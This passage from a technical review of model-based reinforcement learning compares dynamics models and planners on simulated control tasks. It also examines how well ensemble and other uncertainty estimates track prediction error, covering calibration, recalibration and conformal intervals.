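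Particles also add sampling error. Sharma and Precup illustrate this with two actions whose true expected values are 0.057 and 0.025. Only a narrow band of next states is valuable, so a few samples may miss it and make the worse action look better.

Their planner, Moment-Compatible Analytic Planning (MoCA), computes the average exactly. It merges the ensemble's noise and disagreement into one Gaussian with mean *m* and variance *v*. It also represents the value of a state, meaning the return the agent expects from there, as a weighted sum of Gaussian-shaped bumps. In one dimension, with weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, centres *c<sub>i</sub>* and sharpness λ<sub>*i*</sub>, the expected value is

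$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{1+\lambda_i v}}\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda_i(m-c_i)^2}{2(1+\lambda_i v)}\right).$$

Suppose there is a single bump at 0 with weight and sharpness 1. Raising the variance from 0 to 0.36 lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.86 if the predicted mean is 0, but raises it from 0.14 to 0.20 if the mean is 2. As in PILCO, uncertainty makes a plan look worse if it is predicted to hit the target and better if it is predicted to miss.

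MoCA applies the formula one step at a time and adds the expected value of the next state to the immediate reward. It does this only for states and actions in the real data, which limits model exploitation. Merging the two kinds of uncertainty is correct for a single step, but over many steps it has the same effect on the learned values as redrawing: disagreement is counted as fresh noise at each step. An agent also cannot use the merged variance to decide where to explore.

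Sharma and Precup tested MoCA on two small simulated tasks with noisy observations, using ten seeds. On both tasks, MoCA earned more reward than a version that used only the predicted mean, and on the pendulum task it also beat versions that averaged 4 or 16 samples. About 68 per cent of outcomes on the pendulum task fell within one predicted standard deviation, as expected for a Gaussian. The noise was Gaussian by design, which suits the method. The method would be harder to apply to larger robots, because the number of bumps needed to represent the value function rises steeply with the number of state variables.

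## Which model earns the highest return

Many papers introduce a new dynamics model and a new planner together, so it is hard to tell which improved the return. To isolate the model's effect, researchers have to keep the planner fixed. In 2021 Arcieri and colleagues did this for five of the models described above, and concrete dropout achieved the highest return on five of six tasks. But their dropout network had a different loss and more units than the other networks, so dropout itself may not be the reason for the higher returns.

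### Five models, one planner

The five models were a single deterministic network, a deterministic ensemble, an anchored ensemble, a concrete dropout network and a Gaussian process (GP). Each ensemble had five members, and the dropout network averaged its predictions over 20 forward passes. With every model, the agent planned by random shooting, using 500 action sequences of 20 steps, and the model trained on only the latest 2,000 transitions. Arcieri and colleagues ran each model on each task with five random seeds.

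| Task | State variables | Action variables | Steps per episode | Episodes run | Episodes that fit in 2,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 1 | 100 | 35 | 20 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 11 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Reacher | 9 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 500 | 100 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 500 | 100 | 4 |

The three pendulum tasks penalise the agent for letting a pendulum or pole lean away from upright. Reacher is an arm that has to reach a target, Hopper is a one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner. The next table gives the average returns on the pendulum tasks, with standard errors. All rewards on these tasks are penalties, so a return closer to zero is better.

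| Model | Pendulum | InvertedPendulum | InvertedDoublePendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deterministic network | −424.68 ± 25.76 | −279.52 ± 39.41 | −66.19 ± 2.08 |
| Deterministic ensemble | −352.50 ± 22.41 | −81.48 ± 18.98 | −48.37 ± 1.82 |
| Concrete dropout | −315.40 ± 18.70 | −126.17 ± 29.67 | −34.95 ± 1.67 |
| Anchored ensemble | −407.99 ± 26.62 | −289.99 ± 40.06 | −58.54 ± 2.03 |
| Gaussian process | −417.49 ± 24.33 | −115.58 ± 34.45 | −53.03 ± 1.98 |

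Some of these gaps could be due to chance. On Pendulum, dropout led the deterministic ensemble by 37 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 29. On InvertedPendulum, the ensemble led the GP by 34 points, with a standard error of about 39. Dropout's lead on the double pendulum is much clearer, at 13 points with a standard error of about 2.5.

Dropout also had the highest return on the other three tasks, and its lead was largest on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The deterministic ensemble beat the single network on all three, with returns of −34.05 against −35.22 on Reacher, −71.32 against −80.08 on HalfCheetah and −601.73 against −750.75 on Hopper. The GP did well on Reacher but failed completely on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

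These returns were collected during training, so they reflect how fast a model learns as well as its final performance. On Reacher, dropout and the GP reached good returns after a couple of episodes, or about 100 transitions. The other models needed about 20 episodes.

The single network ran fastest, and both ensembles took about five times as long on every task. Dropout and the GP took about as long as the ensembles on the easy tasks, but on HalfCheetah dropout took about 15 times as long as the single network and the GP about 30 times. The methods weren't given equal computing time, so the HalfCheetah result doesn't show that dropout is the best choice when computing time is fixed. An ensemble of about 15 single networks could have run in the time that dropout took.

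### What else differed between the models

#### The loss

Dropout was the only neural model with a learned variance. Arcieri and colleagues took its success as support for learning both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But they define their tasks' dynamics as deterministic, so there was no aleatoric uncertainty to learn. The likelihood loss might still have helped, because it changes how much each transition influences the predicted mean. An ensemble could have used the same loss, so any such benefit would not be specific to dropout.

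#### The size of the network

The dropout network was also larger than the other networks on all six tasks. On Pendulum it had two layers of 100 units, while the single network and each member of the deterministic ensemble had two layers of 32, so it had about ten times as many connections between the hidden layers. On two of the three harder tasks it had three layers of 1,024 units, while the others had three layers of 250, so it had about 17 times as many of these connections. On those two tasks, all five members of the deterministic ensemble together had less than a third as many as the dropout network.

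Dropout needs spare units, and it may make a large network usable with 2,000 transitions by protecting against overfitting. A fair comparison could therefore let each method use its own best network size. The result would then favor the combination of a large network and dropout, and an engineer should not expect the same gain from adding dropout to a small network.

#### The use of uncertainty

The planner used only each model's average prediction, and epistemic uncertainty affected only exploration. Occasionally the agent drew several random actions and took the one whose predicted outcome was most uncertain. The single network gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so its agent explored with random actions. The ensemble's advantage over the single network may therefore come partly from better exploration and partly from averaging five predictions.

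A model with poor uncertainty estimates could still have earned the highest return under these rules if its average predictions were accurate. Arcieri and colleagues did not measure how well any model's uncertainty matched its errors, so their ranking does not show which model estimates uncertainty best. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives dropout's uncertainty a larger role by combining it with trajectory sampling, which lets the uncertainty affect the plan.

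### Why anchoring may have done badly

Arcieri and colleagues were surprised that the anchored ensemble did not generally earn higher returns than a single network. Among the pendulum tasks, it was clearly better only on the double pendulum. Its returns also varied a lot between seeds.

One possible reason is that they used each network's anchor as its starting weights, which Pearce and colleagues had found works less well than drawing the two separately.

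Planning with the average prediction may also have put anchoring at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, the robot's second motor was off in every stored transition. With a prior variance of 1, each anchored network keeps its own random estimate of that motor's effect, and the average of five such estimates has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The planner therefore plans as if the unused motor had a sizeable effect in a random direction. In a plain ensemble whose starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.045.

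The large disagreement between the anchored networks indicates that this prediction is unreliable. A planner that uses only the average prediction includes the random effect but ignores the disagreement, so it may choose a plan that depends on that effect. One could test this conjecture by giving the same anchored ensemble to a planner that penalises disagreement.

In the noisy cart-pole test by Pearce and colleagues, however, anchoring performed best as the noise increased. The two results are compatible because the anchored loss includes an assumed noise variance, which is useful if the task is noisy. In a deterministic simulator, the correct noise variance is zero, and any larger value pulls the networks away from data they should fit exactly.

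### Gaussian processes and the 2,000-transition limit

Arcieri and colleagues acknowledge that the GP may have failed on HalfCheetah and Hopper because it was limited to 2,000 transitions, which weakens these results as evidence against GPs. That limit covers only the last four of 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and Hopper, compared with 40 of 50 on Reacher, where the GP did well.

A GP predicts directly from its stored data, so deleting a transition removes its influence on the GP's predictions, except for any effect it had on the kernel. A neural network that continues training from its current weights can retain some of what it learned from deleted data. The limit on stored data therefore probably hurt the GP more than the networks. Raising the limit would have been difficult because the GP was already the slowest model and its computation time rises steeply with more data.

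Chua and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018. A GP with moment matching slightly outperformed their own method on a cart-pole task with four state variables, but it required too much computation to run on their three larger tasks. In both studies, the GP did well on some small problems, but neither study shows how well a GP could do on a running robot with enough data.

### Learned variance and ensembling, tested separately

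Chua and colleagues come closer to explaining why dropout did best, although they did not test dropout. They trained single networks and ensembles, each with and without a learned variance, and used the same planner with all of them. The tasks were the cart-pole, a robot arm with seven joints that had to reach a target or push an object, and HalfCheetah. The table ranks the four models overall by final return.

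| | Point predictions, trained with squared error | Learned variance, trained with the Gaussian likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Fourth | Second |
| Ensemble of five | Third | First |

The probabilistic ensemble earned the highest return on every task except the cart-pole. The single probabilistic network and the deterministic ensemble were close behind it, and the single deterministic network was worst. Learned variance and ensembling each raised the return, and combining them raised it further.

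If this ranking also holds for the tasks that Arcieri and colleagues used, their comparison favored the dropout network. They compared it with two kinds of network from the weaker column of the table and left out the probabilistic ensemble, which was probably its strongest competitor. Their result is good evidence that a large concrete dropout network can beat a small deterministic ensemble, but it does not show that dropout beats ensembling when both use the same loss.

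The single probabilistic network came second, slightly ahead of an ensemble, even though the ensemble represents epistemic uncertainty and the single network does not. This is surprising if uncertainty helps mainly by identifying unfamiliar states for the planner. Chua and colleagues conclude that using uncertainty during training matters a great deal, while more advanced ways of carrying it through a plan bring only minor improvements. Better average predictions may have produced much of the gain.

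#### When propagation mattered more

Some of their other tests show more benefit from carrying uncertainty through the plan. When the planning horizon was too long, methods that ignored uncertainty performed poorly on HalfCheetah, while particle methods were robust. Chua and colleagues explain that the particles drift apart, so rewards far in the future depend less on the planned actions and have little effect on which plan is chosen. This protection matters less when the horizon is well chosen.

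The benefit also increased when Chua and colleagues added random noise to the cart-pole's actions, with a standard deviation equal to 10 per cent of the permitted range. Consistent returns then generally required a probabilistic ensemble and a method that carried its uncertainty forward. Moment matching was competitive on small tasks but unreliable on HalfCheetah.

Discarding the variance did far more harm in PILCO, which does not replan during a trial. Planning with the mean alone is less risky for an agent that replans often, especially if the task has little noise.

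#### Curves that show the best return so far

Chua and colleagues also compared their complete method with other algorithms. On HalfCheetah, it needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic to reach similar performance. Their learning curves show the highest return so far in each run, averaged over ten runs. This measure favours erratic methods. Suppose two methods average 100 per trial, with standard deviations of 5 and 20. After 100 trials, their expected best returns are about 113 and 150. The curves therefore show how quickly a method can first achieve a good return, but not how reliably it can do so again.

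### How the planner and the benchmark affect the ranking

Using the same planner for every model makes a comparison fairer, but it can limit the return any model earns. Arcieri and colleagues chose random shooting partly because an earlier benchmark had found it competitive with the cross-entropy method when the model was complex. Chua and colleagues compared the two planners on HalfCheetah, using the simulator in place of a learned model so that the predictions were perfect. Each planner could try 2,500 action sequences, which the cross-entropy method split into five rounds of 500. The cross-entropy method earned a significantly higher return than random shooting.

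HalfCheetah has six action variables, so a 20-step plan contains 120 numbers, and 500 random draws cover very little of that space. This limitation of the planner may help explain why the HalfCheetah returns in the 2021 comparison were so low. HalfCheetah's reward is forward speed minus a tenth of the squared size of the action, so a robot that stood still and applied no torque would score 0.

A robot that draws each of its six commands at random between −1 and 1 and makes no progress would incur an average action penalty of 0.2 per step, or 100 per episode, giving a return of −100. The two deterministic models did only slightly better, averaging about −80 and −71 over training. Their ranking may not hold for a planner that can make the robot run.

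The choice of task can also favour one kind of model. Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021) compared models only on the Acrobot task, where mixture density networks did best. Such a network outputs several weighted Gaussians, so a single network can predict two or more separate outcomes. Arcieri and colleagues object that Acrobot is known to suit models of this kind, and that results on one small task are weak evidence of how models perform on others.

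Testing on more tasks helps, but even tasks with the same name can give different results. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared different implementations of Hopper and found that conclusions about model-free, model-based and reward-free algorithms did not carry over from one implementation to another. Dropout's large lead on Hopper was measured on one implementation with its own reward function, so it may not apply to the others.

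*Stealing That Free Lunch* reports a similar problem for methods that, like MBPO, train a policy on imagined transitions. These methods perform well on control tasks from OpenAI Gym, but their performance can drop significantly on the DeepMind Control Suite, even though the tasks are similar and the physics simulator is the same. An engineer choosing a model for a particular robot should therefore give more weight to a small test on that robot than to a ranking from either benchmark.

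### GPs, deep kernels and ensembles as guides to exploration

In 2025, Caron and colleagues compared sparse GPs, deep kernels and probabilistic ensembles, using a planner that uses epistemic uncertainty directly. Rewards are rare in their tasks, so the agent has to explore systematically to find any. The return therefore depends more on the uncertainty estimates than it did in the 2021 comparison.

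#### The exploration bonus

The agent adds a bonus to the predicted reward. The bonus is the amount that a step should teach it about the environment, which Caron and colleagues call the expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s,a)=H\big[p(s'\mid s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[H\big[p(s'\mid s,a,\theta)\big]\Big].$$

Here *H* is entropy, *s*′ is the next state and θ is one plausible model of the dynamics. The first term is the uncertainty of the combined prediction. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which model was right. Their difference is the epistemic uncertainty.

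For a single state variable with Gaussian predictions, noise variance σ² and epistemic variance *e*, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{EIG}=\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{e}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the earlier example, ice had a noise variance of 0.02 and a disagreement of 0.34, while gravel had 0.36 and 0.004 respectively. The bonus is 1.45 for ice and 0.006 for gravel, about 260 times larger for ice. A bonus based on disagreement alone was only 85 times larger for ice, because it ignored the higher noise on gravel, which makes each outcome there less informative.

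For an ensemble, the same quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' predictions. It cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of members, which is 1.61 for five members. Once the predictions no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not raise the bonus. A GP's bonus has a different ceiling, which depends on its prior variance and noise level.

Caron and colleagues prove that the bonus shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that the posterior converges to the true dynamics. For a GP with a suitable Matérn kernel they also give a rate. With *n* transitions, *d* input dimensions and a function of smoothness α, the bonus shrinks in proportion to

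$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)} .$$

With α = 2 and two input dimensions, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data. With 23 dimensions, the number of state and action variables in HalfCheetah, it takes about 11,600 times as much. No method can achieve a better worst-case rate with passively collected data, so the slow rate is not specific to GPs. Real dynamics usually have more structure than the worst case, and an agent that chooses its data may do better.

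#### Same model, different bonus

Caron and colleagues compared two bonuses in Mountain Car, keeping everything else the same. In this task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added noise to the car's motion and trained an ensemble on the resulting transitions. The agent then trained its policy on imagined 100-step rollouts. Its bonus was either the expected information gain or the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction, which also includes the noise.

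When the noise varied with position and speed, the agent using information gain solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, and the agent using entropy did so in 8. When the noise was constant, they succeeded in 17 and 10 runs, respectively. Both agents used the same kind of model and planner, so this is clear evidence that separating epistemic uncertainty from noise can raise the return. A model-free agent that received the same bonuses only after each real step did no better than random actions in the constant-noise version.

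#### Same bonus, different models

Caron and colleagues compared the models on a chain of 50 states. The agent starts in the second state and can move left, move right or stay. The first state gives a reward of 0.001, which creates an incentive to stay there, and the last gives a reward of 1. GPs and deep kernels did only marginally better than the ensemble. All three explored better than several model-free agents, including two with exploration bonuses. Caron and colleagues conclude that the ensemble's approximate posterior is reliable enough to guide exploration.

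The deep kernel in this comparison used a distance-preserving network to prevent feature collapse. Caron and colleagues also added MC dropout and saw no further improvement. Their ensembles had 5, 7 or 10 members, and they noticed no appreciable gain beyond 10.

A better model can show little advantage on the chain. The dynamics amount to adding or subtracting one, and an agent that has learned this needs only to keep moving right. In a second test with 100 states, all three models led the agent through the whole chain in about 150 steps, compared with a minimum of 98. An engineer can't infer from this near tie how the models would compare on a robot that has many joints and makes contact with its surroundings.

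Caron and colleagues then tested harder tasks, including two mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a goal. Their full method was the only one of four that reached the goal in both. In simpler mazes, planning without the bonus helped little, so the gain came from combining planning with the bonus. These experiments varied the bonus and the use of planning but kept the same dynamics model.

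## Whether stated uncertainty tracks prediction error

The return achieved with a model does not show whether the model's uncertainty matches its errors, so researchers test this in two ways. Calibration tests the size of the uncertainty. A calibrated model's 90 per cent intervals contain the observed next state 90 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. Rank correlation tests whether the model is more uncertain about the predictions that turn out worse.

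Spearman's correlation is the usual measure of whether uncertainties and errors fall in the same order. It replaces each uncertainty and each error with its rank, then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose a robot spends equal time on four kinds of ground, and prediction errors on each are Gaussian. Model A's stated standard deviation is a tenth of the correct value on each kind of ground, and Model B's is 2.8 cm everywhere.

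| Ground | True standard deviation of error | A's stated value | Truth inside A's 90% interval | B's stated value | Truth inside B's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1 cm | 0.1 cm | 13% | 2.8 cm | 100% |
| Grass | 2 cm | 0.2 cm | 13% | 2.8 cm | 98% |
| Gravel | 3 cm | 0.3 cm | 13% | 2.8 cm | 88% |
| Ice | 4 cm | 0.4 cm | 13% | 2.8 cm | 75% |

Model B's 90 per cent intervals contain the truth 90 per cent of the time on average, so it passes the calibration test at that level even though its uncertainty is the same on concrete as on ice. It fails at other levels, and its 50 per cent intervals contain the truth 61 per cent of the time. But a model that used the overall mix of the four error distributions as its prediction everywhere would pass at every level, and its uncertainty would still be the same on all four surfaces. Model A ranks the four surfaces correctly but is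 badly calibrated, because its uncertainties are ten times too small. A planner that subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward can correct for this with a larger multiple, but B's uncertainty is constant, so no multiple of it would help the planner distinguish between surfaces.

Even a perfect uncertainty estimate does not reach a Spearman correlation of 1 with the size of the error, because an error drawn from a wide distribution can still be small. If the true standard deviations in two states are 1 and 2, the more uncertain state produces the larger error only 70 per cent of the time ((2/π) arctan 2).

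Singh found that the released dynamics model of a four-legged robot showed the same pattern as Model A. Over rollouts of up to 100 steps, the Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Errors grow along a rollout, so the step count would also rank them to some extent, but disagreement ranked them better. However, disagreement was far too small as an estimate of the size of the errors. Only 4.6 per cent of errors fell within one stated standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated Gaussian.

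The stated uncertainty was already 6.6 times too small after one step, and 31 times too small after 100. A fixed penalty weight cannot correct a factor that grows with the number of steps. The ensemble members share most of their network, which limits how far they can disagree. The code also feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them at every step, so their differences do not build up. When Singh let each member follow its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

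### Six measures from one ensemble

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares six measures of uncertainty that agents use to penalise doubtful predictions. All six are computed from the same probabilistic ensemble, so differences between them cannot be due to differences in the networks.

The table applies the measures to the first worked example of disagreement. The five means are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 in the familiar state, and 0.2, 0.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.9 in the unfamiliar one. The learned variance is 0.02 in both. The last two measures depend on a randomly chosen member, here the fourth, and the sampled state equals that member's mean.

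| Measure | Definition | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum aleatoric | Largest learned noise of any member | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | Largest distance between two members' means | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Ensemble variance | Total variance: average learned variance plus disagreement | 0.024 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | Square root of the ensemble variance | 0.15 | 0.60 |
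| Log-likelihood variance | Sample a next state from one member, compute its log-likelihood under every member, and take the variance | 0.015 | 65 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | Kullback–Leibler divergence between one member's Gaussian and a single Gaussian fitted to the others | 0.012 | 1.07 |

MOPO uses the maximum aleatoric measure as its penalty. MOReL, a similar algorithm, uses the maximum pairwise difference, which is the closest of the six measures to pure disagreement.

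#### Other policies' data and exploited states

Lu and colleagues tested the measures on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using public datasets of transitions from policies of different skill. In the transfer test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on the others, which contain real transitions that the ensemble had not seen.

Their other protocol tests the states that a planner seeks out when it exploits the model:

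1. Train policies inside the model for 500 iterations with no uncertainty penalty.
2. Compare each policy's predicted return with its real return, and keep the five whose returns the model overestimates most.
3. Run those policies in the model and record the uncertainty at every step.
4. Load each imagined state and action into the simulator, and compare the true next state with the predicted one.

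The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the squared error, averaged over the datasets.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploited states | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
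| Maximum aleatoric | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation was best or tied for best in every column. It includes the learned variance, so its score is not evidence that disagreement between the networks alone tracks error well. The maximum aleatoric measure came close even though these simulators are deterministic, presumably because the learned variance reflects the networks' errors in fitting the data.

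Lu and colleagues attribute the weak result for log-likelihood variance to the sensitivity of likelihoods. The measure divides squared distances by the learned variance and then squares the results, so halving the learned variance quadruples the measure. The leave-one-out divergence has the further problem that it depends on which member the algorithm happens to pick. In the worked example's familiar state, picking the first member instead of the fourth raises the divergence from 0.012 to 0.36.

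On HalfCheetah, the best measure's correlation with prediction error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 in the states reached by policies that exploit the model, where reliable uncertainty estimates matter most for planning. These policies were trained without an uncertainty penalty. The correlation could be even lower for policies trained with one, because they gain most from errors that the penalty misses.

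#### From ranking to return

Lu and colleagues tested whether better uncertainty measures also raise returns by running an automatic search over the measure, the penalty weight, the rollout length and the number of networks. The search chose the ensemble variance or standard deviation on nine of 12 datasets. The tuned agents scored 65.2 on average, against 34.2 for MOPO. Much of that gain may come from the other settings, since the search often chose far longer rollouts than MOPO's.

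The search also showed that rank correlation is not enough to judge an uncertainty penalty. Variance and standard deviation rank states almost identically, but using variance brought large gains on HalfCheetah and never worked well on Hopper. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so its relative size matters as well as how it ranks states. A state with three times the standard deviation of another has nine times the variance, so the planner avoids it much more strongly when the penalty uses variance.

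### Error and distance from the data

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the measures track error or distance from the training data. They labelled the 10 per cent of imagined steps with the largest errors and, separately, the 10 per cent farthest from any stored state and action. The ensemble standard deviation ranked a high-error step above an ordinary one 90 per cent of the time, but a far-off step above a nearer one 79 per cent of the time. For the most extreme 1 per cent of steps, the figures were 93 and 90 per cent.

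The ensemble's stated uncertainty can therefore be low for a state far from the training data. As rollouts drifted away from that data, errors came in spikes rather than growing steadily, and predictions could become accurate again afterwards.

A planner benefits from a penalty that tracks prediction error rather than distance from the training data. Suppose a robot's data cover speeds only up to 2 metres per second, but its physics is much the same at 2.5. If the networks extrapolate correctly, a penalty on distance would needlessly rule out a faster gait. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may owe some of their success to imagined transitions that are unfamiliar but accurate.

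*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case against avoiding unfamiliar regions. In its toy task, the data cover only a diagonal strip of a square, and the highest rewards lie outside it. Uncertainty did rise with distance from the strip, and MOPO's penalised policy never reached those rewards. The paper's method trains a second policy to seek uncertainty, uses it to collect imagined transitions, and then trains the final policy on them with the penalty restored. The final policy reached the high rewards. This method works only if the model extrapolates well, as it evidently did in the toy task.

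The same confidence is a fault in a novelty alarm. An operator may want to know that a robot has entered untested conditions even if five networks agree about what will happen next, because they may all extrapolate wrongly in the same way. The simulators in these tests also obey the same physical laws everywhere, so a state far from the training data is easier to predict than a real robot's first encounter with ice. High scores for predicting error are therefore weak evidence that a measure would work as a novelty alarm, and that use needs a separate test on labelled anomalies.

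Adding a distance term to the uncertainty may make the ranking of errors worse. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested an equal mix of disagreement and distance on models that predict image features or other learned representations of a simulated runner. The mix slightly improved the ranking in the model family used to develop it, but in two other families it lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388. Distance alone gave correlations of 0.521 and 0.140 in those two families.

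In the first family, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.027 when they were random. Vakalis concludes that disagreement ranks errors only near the training data. The results of Lu and colleagues are more favorable, but the two studies differ too much in their actions and kinds of model to show which conclusion is more general.

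### When the model is too small

The networks in an ensemble may also agree on a wrong prediction in a familiar state if they are too simple to represent the dynamics. Abbas and colleagues call this model inadequacy and distinguish it from uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the best function a small network can represent is off by 0.5 in some state, and the disagreement there is 1/*N* after *N* transitions. As the number of transitions grows from 10 to 10,000, the disagreement falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, but the squared error stays at or above 0.25.

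In a test of planning on Acrobot, the agent estimated the value of each action partly from imagined rollouts of different lengths. These rollouts could speed up learning when the model had 64 or 128 hidden units, but could ruin it when the model had only 4 or 16.

A selective version of the agent gives less weight to uncertain rollouts. The weight on a rollout of *h* steps is

$$w_h=\frac{\exp(-\sigma^2_{1:h}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{H}\exp(-\sigma^2_{1:i}/\tau)},$$

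where σ²<sub>1:*h*</sub> is the sum of the variances over its steps, *H* is the longest rollout and τ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. With τ = 0.1, accumulated variances of 0.05 after one step and 0.25 after two give weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

When the weights came from the learned variance, even the model with four units helped the agent learn faster than a model-free agent, and both finished at the same level. The agent did about as well at first with weights from ensemble disagreement, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the networks had converged on similar wrong answers. They also trained a model with the Gaussian likelihood and used its rollouts without selection, but that agent still failed, so the loss function alone does not explain the benefit.

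An engineer who sees high errors where disagreement is low should therefore try a larger network before collecting more data. Until then, the engineer should base any penalty on the total variance, which includes the learned noise.

### Recalibration

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, an engineer can correct them without retraining it. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the following steps to the usual learning loop:

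1. Set aside some of the stored transitions and train the model on the rest.
2. For each transition set aside, record the probability *p* that the model gave to outcomes at or below the observed one.
3. Learn a function *R*(*p*) that gives how often the recorded values are at or below *p*.
4. Replace every probability *p* that the model states with *R*(*p*).

If the stated standard deviation is half the true one, outcomes fall below the model's stated 95th percentile only 79 per cent of the time, so *R*(0.95) = 0.79. The real 95th percentile is the model's stated 99.95th percentile, and correcting for this doubles the width of the intervals. The same correction applies in every state, so it can fix Model A from the first example, but it can't make Model B distinguish between the surfaces.

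Malik and colleagues tested recalibration on a supermarket task, in which an agent orders perishable goods without knowing the next day's demand. The size of the uncertainty determines how much spare stock to order. The model was a dropout network trained on sales of 100 products. Without recalibration, the agent ordered too little, wasting 3,148 units and running short by 17,358. With recalibration, it wasted 7,466 and ran short by 9,327, so the total loss fell from 20,506 units to 16,793.

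Malik and colleagues also recalibrated the probabilistic ensemble of Chua and colleagues. On HalfCheetah, the recalibrated agent reached near-optimal performance with about half as much data as the original, and on two other tasks it did at least as well. Their curves show the best return so far, which can make an erratic method look better than it is. They accept that an uncalibrated model may still work well for planning if it ranks the actions correctly.

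### Conformal intervals

Recalibration becomes exact only with unlimited data. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee with a finite number *n* of held-out transitions. A common version computes a score for each one,

$$r_i=\frac{|y_i-\mu(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)},$$

and sorts the scores. If α is the permitted rate of misses, let *q* be the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The interval for a new state and action is μ(*x*) ± *q*σ(*x*).

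With 99 held-out transitions and α = 0.1, *q* is the 90th smallest score. If the new transition is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the interval at least 90 per cent of the time, however bad the model is. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) therefore uses a learned covariance only for the shape of its error regions and sets their size from the held-out data.

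The guarantee holds on average over states, so intervals like Model B's would satisfy it. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) addresses this by scaling the uncertainty separately in different regions of states and actions. Its guarantee covers the first step of a plan and extends to later steps only if the approximate dynamics are linear and the controller meets further assumptions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) extends local calibration to new environments that look similar to those in the data.

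Whole plans are harder to cover. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a simple solution that divides the permitted miss rate equally among the steps. For 90 per cent coverage of a 20-step plan, each step then needs 99.5 per cent coverage, which takes at least 199 held-out examples and gives wide intervals. The paper instead uses a tighter method that scores the whole trajectory.

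Successive states in a trajectory are also rarely exchangeable, so *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) keeps updating *q* while the system runs.

#### When the policy changes

A reinforcement learning agent breaks exchangeability whenever it improves its policy, because the new policy visits different states and takes different actions. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured the effect on a fixed image-based model of a real robot arm. From 192 recorded transitions, they drew the calibration data mostly from small movements and the test data mostly from large ones. Under the strongest shift, nominal 90 per cent regions contained the truth 55.0 per cent of the time.

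They restored coverage by giving each held-out transition a weight,

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},$$

where *d* is how often a policy visits a state and π is how often it takes the action there. A transition that the new policy would produce three times as often counts three times as much. With the exact weights, coverage rose to 91.0 per cent. With weights learned by a classifier that tells old data from new, it was 90.9 per cent.

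The correction lets a few heavily weighted transitions dominate the result, so under the strongest shift, 500 calibration samples were only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones. The correction also requires the old data to include every kind of state and action that the new policy produces, and the dynamics to stay the same. A conformal interval therefore offers no guarantee in a state unlike those in the old data or after a motor has weakened.

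### Errors that build up in a latent space

The exploitation test of Lu and colleagues restarts the simulator from each imagined state, so it measures the error of one step and not how far the imagined state has already moved from where the robot would really be. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues studied that accumulated error in the kind of model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts future latent states without producing further images.

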